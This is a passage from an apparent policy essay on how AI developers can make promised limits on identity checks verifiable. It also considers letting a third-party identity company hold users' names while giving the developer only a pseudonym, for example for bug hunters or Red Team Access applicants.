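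Developers who promise to limit identity checks to a few capabilities could make that promise easier to verify by listing those capabilities, announcing additions in advance and publishing the share of users they ask for identification each quarter. If that share rose from 1 percent to 20 percent, the checks would no longer be confined to a few capabilities, even if the list were still short.

For people who need both privacy and restricted access, the identity company could hold the name and give the developer only a pseudonym and the result of the check. The developer could still monitor the account and ban it permanently, and the identity company would reveal the name only under conditions the user had read beforehand. This would suit a bug hunter who works under a pseudonym and wants a lower tier. It would be much harder to offer for Red Team Access, where the reviewer must examine a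 firm's public record, and the identity company's list of names would still be a target for theft.
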